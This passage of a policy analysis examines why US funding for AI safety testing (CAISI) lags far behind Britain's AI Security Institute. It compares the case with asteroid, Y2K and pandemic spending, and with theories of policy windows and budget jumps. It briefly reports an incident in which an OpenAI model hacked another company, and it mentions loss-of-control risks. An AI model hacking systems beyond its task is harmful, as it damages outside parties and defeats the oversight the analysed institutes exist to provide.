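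In December 2022, Congress created a White House office for pandemic policy and raised the budgets of the three main preparedness programs, which develop drugs and vaccines, buy them, and maintain the national stockpile. Together the programs received about $2.7 billion for fiscal 2023, an increase of $365 million. If Congress had kept up that increase for ten years, it would have amounted to about 6 percent of the $65.3 billion plan. Officials also moved $5 billion of unspent COVID-19 money to research on better vaccines and treatments, which would bring the share to about 13 percent.

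Even those gains did not all last. In June 2023 Congress took back roughly $27 billion in unspent COVID-19 money, and that September it let parts of the main preparedness law expire. In 2025 the Trump administration left the new White House office with almost no staff and canceled nearly $500 million of vaccine projects.

More than a million Americans had died by the middle of 2022, so doubt about the danger can't explain this result. Health agencies, drug companies and universities all stood to gain from the plan, so the lack of an agency or of organized beneficiaries can't explain it either. Congress had provided about $4.6 trillion to respond to the pandemic and its economic damage, 70 times what the plan would have cost. This resembles the preference for relief over preparedness that Healy and Malhotra found in disaster spending. But the plan could also have failed because inflation was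 rising, because the parties were fighting over vaccine mandates, or because it depended on a bill that also had to pay for child care and clean energy.

An earlier request did much better, which shows that Congress doesn't always wait for a disaster before paying to prevent one. In November 2005 President George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic. A deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia, but it had caused no human pandemic. Within eight months Congress had provided $6.1 billion, or 86 percent. It may have helped that Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed the government and that the request was about a tenth the size of the later plan.

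The influenza plan can be roughly compared with Project BioShield, which addresses a danger that does have an enemy. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for BioShield to buy drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The influenza plan received slightly more in much less time. Congress was therefore willing to spend on a similar scale to protect against a natural virus and against terrorists, although some of the influenza money also improved defenses against terrorism.

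### The cases side by side

The table compares these dangers with AI safety.

| | Asteroids | Year-2000 problem | Pandemics after COVID-19 | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | None | None | None for natural outbreaks | Some misuse, but not accidents |
| Responsible agency | NASA, by law since 2005 | Each agency for its own computers | Several health agencies | CAISI, with no law of its own |
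| Organized beneficiaries | Laboratories, contractors, astronauts' program | The agencies themselves, repair firms | Drug companies, universities, health departments | A few advocacy groups, AI companies with mixed interests |
| Known remedy | Telescopes; deflection since 2022 | Yes, and easy to test | Partly, especially vaccines | Testing exists; reliable control does not |
| Cost to industry | None | About $90 billion | Little | Little for testing, perhaps a lot for rules |
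| Public attention | Occasional | High by 1999 | Very high, then fading | Rising in 2026, but a low priority for voters |
| Federal budget result | $3.7 million in 2009, $296.7 million in 2024, then a planned fall | $8.5 billion in about five years | A small part of the $65.3 billion plan | Up to $10 million a year for CAISI |

A program can clearly get a budget much larger than CAISI's without an enemy, though the growth of the export-control bureau suggests that having one can help. Congress's decision to fund an asteroid telescope is evidence that the lack of an enemy is not the main obstacle to funding AI safety.

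Belief in a danger isn't enough to get money for preventing it. By 2005 Congress had accepted the case for finding large asteroids, but NASA waited years for the money. Belief may still be necessary, because none of the funded programs dealt with a danger that most officials dismissed. Public attention was not enough for the pandemic plan, and asteroid defense made its first big gains without much of it.

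The constituency explanation fits better. Before Congress funded DART, a laboratory needed the work. The earlier increases for asteroid searches helped a program that wanted somewhere to send astronauts, and the year-2000 money went to agencies that wanted to keep their own computers running. In each case an organization had a reason to want the money apart from the public benefit. Such a constituency may be necessary for funding to grow quickly, though the pandemic plan shows that it isn't sufficient when the request is very large.

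This conclusion has a weakness, because almost any program benefits somebody once it is funded. Spending creates contractors and jobs, which can then be mistaken for the reason the program got money. DART is the best evidence because the laboratory's need came before the funding. The asteroid search before 2010 is weaker evidence, since astronomers already wanted telescope time but had too little influence.

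Funding may also depend on a known remedy, but that requirement can't be very strict. Congress paid for DART to find out whether deflection would work, and it paid for computer repairs while the estimated cost more than tripled. But in both cases officials could describe the work the money would buy, and CAISI can do the same. Uncertainty about how to control very advanced AI is therefore a poor reason to spend less on AI testing than on asteroid surveys.

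Free riding seems less important than the public-goods account implies, at least for programs that one rich country can afford alone. An asteroid could hit any country, and the United States has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a search that protects them all. One rich country could also afford $100 million a year for CAISI.

None of these cases shows how the fear of falling behind a rival affects spending. Finding asteroids doesn't slow down an American industry that is racing a Chinese one. Companies paid heavily for year-2000 repairs, but their own computers would otherwise have failed, and their foreign competitors faced the same deadline. Reactor owners pay fees for federal oversight, but that doesn't show whether a government would charge AI companies during a race.

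### How far the comparison can be trusted

Three past dangers are too few to establish a rule. They differ in several ways at once, and one mistake in the table could overturn a conclusion about which conditions are necessary for funding. People also remember the year-2000 problem partly because the government spent so much on it. Dangers that nobody funded are easier to overlook, so a list of famous cases makes funding look more common than it is.

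Whether a danger seems well funded also depends on the standard used. Pandemic preparedness looks underfunded compared with the $65.3 billion plan, but its three main programs received about nine times as much in 2023 as asteroid defense did in 2024. Asteroid defense looks like a success because its budget started near zero. Pandemic preparedness could still be the more neglected of the two relative to the deaths it might prevent. Dividing each budget by the expected harm would be a fairer comparison, but for AI that requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is, which is disputed.

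The best further test would be a single danger with two remedies, only one of which has an organized group behind it, and severe solar storms come close. They can send damaging currents through power lines, and in March 1989 one blacked out Quebec for nine hours. Governments can pay for warning satellites, which laboratories and contractors want to build, or for equipment that protects the grid's transformers, which has fewer sellers and which power companies might have to install and maintain. Support for the satellites seems strong. NASA sought $54.9 million for its space weather program in fiscal 2026, up from $40.5 million in 2024, even though the same request would have nearly halved its science budget.

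If Congress funded the satellites generously and neglected the transformers, neither doubt about solar storms nor the lack of an enemy could explain the difference, because both apply equally to the two remedies. Organized support for the satellites would be the more likely reason. But a researcher would first have to check that the two remedies offered similar protection per dollar, since Congress might be choosing the more cost-effective one.

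## Why spending differs between countries

The leading AI companies are mostly American, yet Britain spends far more than the United States on testing their models. According to a November 2026 Associated Press report on ABC News, America's CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. The dangers of AI are much the same in both countries, so something that differs between them must explain the gap.

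The ratio depends on the exchange rate and on which British budget one uses. In October 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million, about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the £60 million that DSIT planned for UK AISI in 2026/27 is worth $80.5 million. CAISI's $10 million is about 12 percent of that.

The one-eighth figure seems to leave out an additional £120 million for UK AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced this money in October without giving the number of years it covers. If the institute spent it evenly over four years, its total budget would be £90 million a year, about twelve times CAISI's.

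### How Britain came to spend more

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines and could decide faster than an ordinary ministry.

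Only part of the £100 million was for safety, because the taskforce was also supposed to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that those two tasks stayed in DSIT when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

Hogarth had to hire almost everyone. When he arrived, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the body was by then called, reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of such experience combined. The second progress report (Hogarth, *Frontier AI Taskforce*) gave a total of 150 years. Total years of experience is a crude measure, but the increase shows that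 a government can recruit these researchers quickly.

CAISI's supporters often blame its small staff on the salaries AI companies pay. The British taskforce had the same problem. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because companies offered prestige and a chance to learn as well as money. But the taskforce could offer early access to the companies' models, computing power from Downing Street's data team, and a part in preparing the first global summit on AI safety, which Sunak was to host that November. Sunak also gave up a senior member of his staff, Ollie Ilott, to direct the taskforce.

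The taskforce still had to follow ordinary spending rules. It was part of DSIT, whose top civil servant answered for the taskforce's money, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the department's. The taskforce also had no law of its own. A testing body can therefore get a much larger budget than CAISI's without one, although the lack of a law may make CAISI easier to neglect.

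Sunak promised to invest in the safe development of AI for the rest of the decade (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). He lost the July 2024 election, and although his promise did not bind the new Labour government, it kept the institute. When Labour renamed the institute in February 2025, a minister warned Parliament in a statement that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That June, Labour's spending review gave the institute £240 million, 12 percent of the £2 billion set aside to carry out the government's AI plan (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in the summer of 2026, and his government's first Budget included the extra £120 million.

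By May 2024, before Labour took office, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, later also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In November 2026 the institute briefed Burnham on the growing risks, and he had its letter published. Because the prime minister relies on the institute for advice, it has an advocate when the Treasury allocates money. CAISI has no such advocate and has had no permanent director since July.

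### What other governments spend

Britain's AI safety institute already had an unusually large budget in 2024. That October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a study of the countries that had formed a network of such institutes. According to a summary on veda.ng, a personal website, the study put the British institute's yearly budget at about £50 million and most of the others at around $10 million.

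The next table covers the four countries with a usable yearly figure. The Canadian and Singaporean figures come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an unofficial briefing, and are less certain than the others. The last column divides each yearly figure by rounded national income, so readers can compare the countries without converting currencies.

| Country | Money for the main safety body | Period | Yearly cost per million of national income |
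|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30, without the October addition | £20 |
| Singapore | S$10 million a year | Not fixed | S$13 |
| Canada | C$50 million in total | Five years | C$3 |
| United States | Up to $10 million a year | Fiscal 2026 | $0.34 |

Britain spends about 60 times as much on AI safety as the United States, relative to national income. Counting all of NIST's work on AI, which comes to at least $55 million, would raise the American figure to $1.90 per million dollars of national income, still about a tenth of the British figure.

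Some of the other money pays for work that has little to do with catastrophe. Singapore's institute began in 2022 as a center for trust in digital technology. Canada's institute supports projects on AI in the legal system and on equality between languages. Canada announced its C$50 million as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, so safety received about 2 percent of the package, compared with 12 percent of the British plan.

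The European Union is hard to compare with individual countries because its AI Office is mainly a regulator. The office's powers to inspect and fine companies took effect in August 2026. It also has a safety unit that does similar work to the national institutes, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The European Commission set aside about €46.5 million to start the office. Even if the office had spent all of that on safety in a single year, the total would have been less than €3 for every €1 million of the EU's income.

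Japan's AI safety institute has about 23 staff. Even at a generous $300,000 each, they would cost less than $7 million a year. Neither Japan nor France had announced a budget when *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, compared the institutes. South Korea's institute is part of a large state laboratory for electronics research, so its cost is hard to separate from the laboratory's. Australia announced about A$30 million in late 2025 to set up an institute.

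China has no single testing institute with a published budget, and universities and state laboratories do much of the work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on how they manage the risks of advanced AI, covers whether a government has dedicated money for safety research but not how much, so a country could meet that criterion with a very small program. China might spend more than Britain or less than Canada, so researchers can't use its spending to test the explanations.

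### Explanations that fit badly

All these countries face the same mixture of hostile users and possible accidents, so the lack of an enemy can't explain why Britain spends so much more than the others. Britain might spend more because its officials talked more about enemies. Hogarth's advisory board did include the head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, but the government had committed the £100 million months before it announced the board.

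Doubt about the danger doesn't explain the original gap either. President Biden's administration announced its institute in the same month as Sunak's, and for similar reasons, but the American one started with $10 million. The two governments disagree much more now. Trump dismisses the warnings about AI, while Burnham said in November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That disagreement began after the gap did, though it may widen it.

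Singapore's spending fits poorly with the public-goods explanation, which predicts that a country of six million people would leave the cost to others. Singapore spends a share of its national income on AI safety nearly 40 times as large as the United States does. The sum is small, though, and the center was set up partly for other purposes.

### Where the industry is largest

If fear of falling behind or pressure from companies keeps budgets down, governments should spend least where the AI industry is largest. The United States fits this well, with by far the largest industry and the lowest share in the table.

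The industry explanation fits Britain and Canada poorly. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States, $4.5 billion in Britain and $2.9 billion in Canada. Britain has a larger industry to protect than Canada, yet it spends over six times as large a share of its national income on its institute. France fits the explanation better. Its government turned against binding rules on general-purpose models as the start-up Mistral grew, and it created its own institute only in January 2025, by bringing existing public bodies together.

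British governments have also worried about competition. Kraus notes that they published a plan for AI's economic opportunities while delaying legislation on the technology. Ministers kept funding UK AISI, however, so fear of competition seems to have held back rules but not testing.

The industry explanation could still be right about the United States. AI companies might be able to influence government spending only when their industry is large enough, and no other country has an industry as large as America's. But American AI companies have asked Congress to give CAISI more money, and they gave the British taskforce access to their models from the start.

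### A leader's early decision

The British history fits an institutional explanation best. Sunak wanted a safety body, gave it a large sum before it had any staff, and protected it while it hired. Budget officials then had a large base to start from. Yearly funding rose from about £50 million in 2024 to £66 million in 2025/26, with £60 million planned after that. CAISI's budget stayed flat. Each institute's budget remained fairly close to its starting level even after a new party took power, which broadly fits Wildavsky's account of budgeting.

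Sunak could also act alone more easily than Biden. A British prime minister with a majority can expect Parliament to approve the government's budget, and a spending review sets plans for several years. An American president has to persuade Congress to approve funding every year. If the executive had controlled the money, the funding NIST unsuccessfully requested in March 2024 might have given CAISI a much larger base budget.

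Parliamentary government can't be the whole explanation, because Canada, Japan and Australia have it too. It allows a leader to fund a safety institute generously, but only if the leader wants one. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* contrasts slower efforts in the United States and Japan with institutes built like start-ups, using lessons from the pandemic.

Access to a leader isn't enough either. Burnham has a separate AI taskforce, whose chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to him. It is also modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, but its job is to improve public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. A unit close to the prime minister gets money for the prime minister's priorities. CAISI's move closer to the White House may show whether access brings money when the leader is less interested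 in safety.

There are too few countries to establish why spending differs. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* puts only the British, American and Japanese institutes in its main group of similar bodies, and Japan's budget is unclear. Britain is the one clear exception to low spending, so almost anything peculiar to Britain in 2023 could explain the difference equally well if budgets are the only evidence. Sunak had a personal interest in the subject and a summit to prepare. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the taskforce could recruit researchers nearby. Civil servants also remembered the Vaccine Taskforce as a success.

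### Buying influence

Britain may also spend more because it doesn't lead in AI. Its government can't tell American or Chinese companies how to build their models, but having a respected laboratory gives others a reason to consult it. The government announced the institute in 2023 with a promise that it would deepen "the UK's stake and influence" in AI. Taylor writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems.

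In November 2026 Burnham offered other countries the expertise of Britain's institute, and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that Britain will then chair the group, and that Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit he will host in November 2027. He would have much less to offer them without the institute.

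Buying influence through AI safety spending costs Britain little compared with competing directly in AI. The four largest American AI companies' planned spending on infrastructure in 2026 is almost 9,000 times UK AISI's yearly budget. The United States has less need to buy influence this way, because the companies are under its jurisdiction and it can restrict their exports. This would explain the gap between British and American spending without assuming that either government cares more about safety. It also partly solves the free-rider problem, because Britain keeps the influence even though other countries share the benefit of safer AI.

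Governments claim that almost any program will increase their influence, so such claims are weak evidence of motive. UK AISI's activities are somewhat better evidence. It opened an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests, and ministers want it to examine models from any country and share the results with allies. But an institute concerned only with protecting British people would also need to test foreign models, because British people mostly use those, and San Francisco is a good place to hire.

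Canada, France and Japan have the same reason to spend money on gaining influence, but they spend much less. They may have cheaper ways to get it. France hosted the 2025 summit, and Japan used its turn chairing the G7, a group of rich democracies, to lead talks on a code of conduct for AI developers. Britain's early start may also have reduced the benefit of a second large institute, because allies can already use British research. Canada's institute became a partner of the British one in 2024, which must be cheaper than duplicating its work.

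If influence is the aim, it also affects what the British government is willing to do with its institute. UK AISI has relied on companies to voluntarily let it test models early, and Taylor says it is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If ministers made testing compulsory, they would no longer need companies' goodwill to test models sold in Britain, but a company could then release its newest models elsewhere first.

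## Whether money followed when attention rose in 2026

AI safety became a much bigger political issue during 2026. If budgets had been small because politicians weren't paying attention, they should have grown once politicians started to. Britain added money in October, a month after the heads of several AI companies backed slower development. The United States had not done so by early December, but American officials had made most of their spending decisions before the loudest warnings, so the year is a weaker test of this explanation there.

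### Events and budget decisions

| 2026 | AI and AI policy | Money |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Trump signs the fiscal 2026 law, with up to $10 million for CAISI |
| April | New models show much stronger hacking ability this spring | The administration requests about $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027 |
| May | | House appropriators finish their fiscal 2027 bill |
| June | Trump orders a framework for early access to models | The House Science Committee backs authorizing $20 million a year for CAISI |
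| July | OpenAI discloses that one of its models hacked another company | The administration pledges $5 billion for AI in science |
| September | Amodei, Altman and Musk back slower development; six companies sign the Accord | Congress extends existing funding to December 11 |
| October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Britain promises UK AISI another £120 million |
| November | Burnham warns of a "dangerous tipping point" | The Senate publishes its draft of the fiscal 2027 bill |

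US spending lags behind events because officials set budgets so early. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 law on January 23, according to *Advancing American Strength* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026). Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but agencies start preparing a request more than a year ahead, so officials had probably settled most of the April request during 2025. The first House draft (House Appropriations Committee, 2026) is stamped as printed on April 24. The committee might have heard about the spring's advances in hacking by then, but it couldn't have known about the OpenAI incident in July or the warnings in September. Even the stopgap that funded the government through the autumn came too early, since the House approved it on September 1 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

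The Senate had a better chance to respond. In mid-September, Roll Call's *Winter funding fight brewing* reported that Susan Collins, who chairs the appropriations committee, would probably hold back its bills until after the elections. The committee released the bill that covers CAISI on November 12 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), but the draft's title page is still dated June 2026, so staff may have written most of it before the summer. The summary that opens the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* mentions AI only once, in a list of research fields that "enhance American competitiveness". But the bill provides $81 billion, so a summary could easily omit a few million dollars for CAISI.

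### What the fiscal 2027 bills offer CAISI

The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing, puts the administration's requested increase for CAISI at $16 million and the new total at $27 million, compared with $28 million in NIST's own account. About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and the other $5 million for research on the most advanced models and for publishing evaluations of them. Two months after making this request, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so it is unclear what the $5 million would now pay for.

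Almost no other program at NIST would grow. The administration wanted to raise AI work by $17 million, to $73 million, while cutting quantum research by $28 million and biology by $19 million. The House Appropriations Committee's *H. R. 8845* (2026) cuts NIST's research funding, excluding local projects, to $725 million, so CAISI can get its increase only if older programs with established supporters lose funding.

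The bill's paragraphs on NIST don't mention CAISI. Negotiators will probably set the center's share in an explanatory statement, as they did for fiscal 2026, and they could raise the figure there without changing the bill.

Congress may not approve full-year funding until spring. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that Congress had not finished the 12 annual spending bills and would most likely pass another stopgap. The White House had reportedly suggested extending funding to March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A stopgap normally keeps programs at their existing level, so by the end of March CAISI would have received about $5 million for half a year. If Congress then granted the full $27 million, the center would have $22 million for the other half, more than four times as much. The House bill lets NIST keep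 its research money until the agency spends it, so a late increase would delay CAISI's work, but the money wouldn't expire.

Congress can act faster, as it did in 1998 when it voted emergency money for year-2000 repairs. The administration could also have asked for an exception in the next stopgap funding bill. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the most notable exceptions from a 12-page list that the administration submitted on November 23. They include $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, more than $21 billion for submarines, and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases. None of these is for testing AI, but a few million dollars for CAISI could have been too small to mention. Some money for AI safety could also be in the much larger defense bill.

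### Britain's increase

Britain is a better test of how attention affects budgets because its government can change a budget within weeks. The £120 million that ministers promised in October would raise UK AISI's yearly budget by half if spread over four years. There is little sign that any industry or region had come to depend on the institute in the year since ministers set its earlier budget.

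The increase supports the view that a leader's beliefs matter, since Burnham takes the danger seriously. But he only became prime minister in the summer, and new governments often announce extra spending in their first Budget, so he might have raised the institute's funding even in a year when AI safety got little attention.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people involved in health and transportation policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to learn why the American government takes up some ideas and ignores others. He concluded that three things develop largely independently: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work out, and political conditions such as elections and the national mood. When a crisis or a change in politics brings them together, a "policy window" opens, and someone with a proposal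 ready has a short time to persuade the government to adopt it. The window closes when the news moves on, when nobody has a workable proposal, or when officials feel they have already dealt with the problem.

By autumn 2026 the OpenAI incident had drawn attention to AI safety, and proposals for CAISI's budget ranged from $20 million to $100 million a year. The politics were less favorable, because Trump dismissed the warnings and opposed slowing down. If Kingdon is right, any increase will probably come while the incidents are still fresh, and Congress will probably choose an existing proposal rather than a new one. The Accord may also have ended the chance for an increase by convincing officials that they had done enough.

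In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives campaigners advice that fits this theory. She notes how far political interest fell between the British summit on AI safety in 2023 and the Paris summit in 2025, and recommends preparing detailed policies for when an incident revives it. Until then, she suggests proposing measures that also serve other goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

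### Why budgets jump

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed the idea of punctuated equilibrium, worked with James True to compile inflation-adjusted federal spending figures going back to 1947, and studied how much budgets changed from year to year. If many independent pressures pushed budgets up and down, the yearly changes would roughly follow a bell curve. If the average change were zero and the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, for example, a budget would grow by 50 percent or more in about one of every 3.5 million yearly changes. The real data had far more very large changes than a bell curve predicts, more changes close to zero, and fewer moderate ones.

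Baumgartner and Jones attribute this pattern partly to limited attention. Leaders can consider only a few issues at once, so they leave most budgets to specialists who make small adjustments. A big change also has to get through several committees, both chambers of Congress and the president. Pressure can build for years with little effect and then produce a sudden jump. Later research by Bryan Jones and colleagues found that budgets, which come at the end of the process, change more abruptly than the subjects of congressional hearings.

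On this theory, rising concern about AI should lead to hearings, orders and bills first, and money last. CAISI's budget might stay near $10 million for some time, then grow several times over if AI remains near the top of the agenda. Britain has fewer obstacles between deciding to spend and spending, so its AI safety budget should respond sooner and in smaller steps. Events up to December fit the theory, but two countries are too few to confirm it.

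Raising CAISI's funding to $27 million would be a 170 percent increase. That looks like the kind of jump Baumgartner and Jones describe, but very small programs can easily grow that fast. They studied broad spending categories in which CAISI would be too small to notice, so their results don't show how often programs of its size jump.

Both theories are hard to disprove. If CAISI's budget stays flat, a supporter of Kingdon can argue that the policy window never fully opened, while a supporter of Baumgartner and Jones can argue that the jump is still to come. To test either theory, one has to state in advance how large an increase it predicts and by when.

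### Responses that cost little

Trump responded to the September warnings mainly with measures that required no new money. On September 29, the day the companies signed the Accord, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). He announced the Super Intelligence Force within days. By November he had also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

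A president can order any of these measures alone, but only Congress can raise CAISI's budget, and it may have to cut something else to do so. We would therefore expect the cheap measures to come first even if the government intended to spend more later. These measures might also lead to spending, since the science advisers could recommend a larger testing budget and somebody will need to check whether companies comply with the Accord.

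Congress has followed an executive order with money before. It first funded CAISI in March 2024, five months after President Biden signed his order on AI. It could respond that quickly only because that year's budget was late, as the current one is.

Private donors can also be alarmed about AI without funding safety. In September 2026, Bill Gates said that governments were "way behind" on AI and compared its arrival to an alien invasion, according to The Straits Times' *Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026). His foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over two years to expand access to AI, which fits its existing mission of helping the world's poorest people. A government that becomes worried about AI may likewise keep spending on the goals it already had.

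### The first fair test

The final fiscal 2027 law will be the first fair test of whether Congress responded to the rise in attention. If the next stopgap lasts until February or March, the members elected in November will set the amount, knowing what happened in 2026. The administration had already requested $27 million in April, so only a larger amount would suggest that the summer and autumn events had an effect.

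Congress might instead extend existing funding for the whole year, as it did for fiscal 2025. CAISI would then stay at $10 million without anyone considering whether it needed more. That would be little evidence of Congress's attitude to AI, and better evidence would have to wait for the fiscal 2028 funding decisions.

The administration's fiscal 2028 request will be the first fair test of whether the executive branch responds to the attention with money. It is due by the first Monday in February 2027, though it may be late, as the last one was. Agencies usually send their proposals to the White House budget office in early autumn and revise them over the winter, so officials will have had time to consider the year's incidents.

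### What results in 2027 would mean

| Explanation | Result in its favor | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials doubt the danger | Leading appropriators come to accept the danger, and CAISI gets well over $27 million | Leading appropriators accept the danger but leave CAISI at $10 million |
| Officials expect companies to pay | Congress requires fees or private audits and keeps CAISI's appropriation flat | Congress pays for much more testing out of general taxes |
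| The threat lacks an enemy | New money goes to export controls and defenses against hackers, but not to preventing loss of control | Funding to prevent loss of control grows at least as fast |
| Nobody depends on the money | CAISI grows only after companies need its tests or a local laboratory needs its contracts | Congress gives CAISI about $100 million although no organized group has pressed for it |
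| Nobody can say what money would buy | CAISI presents a detailed spending plan and Congress funds it | Congress ignores a detailed plan, or provides a large sum without one |
| Governments fear falling behind | Members block money for testing because they think it would slow American companies | Congress greatly expands testing while the race with China continues |
| Voters do not ask for prevention | CAISI's budget rises after AI becomes a top issue for voters | CAISI's budget rises sharply while voters still rank AI low |

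Some results would fit several explanations, as the growth of BIS's budget already does. The conditions Congress attaches to CAISI's money could help distinguish between them. If Congress paid for tests of Chinese models but not American ones, the lack of a constituency would not explain the difference well, because the same center would do both kinds of work.

Officials can also pay more attention to AI without becoming more convinced that it is dangerous. Trump talked about AI a great deal in September and still compared the warnings to hoaxes. A flat budget request from his administration would therefore be consistent with the explanation that governments spend little because officials doubt the danger. That explanation would be weakened only if officials came to believe the warnings and still didn't ask for money.

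A major AI disaster in 2027 would make the results much harder to interpret, because it would persuade doubters, frighten voters and suggest what to spend money on at the same time. Congress would probably raise CAISI's budget, but the increase wouldn't show which obstacle had kept the budget low. A year without such a disaster would be more informative, especially if members of the subcommittees that write CAISI's budget explained their decisions in public.
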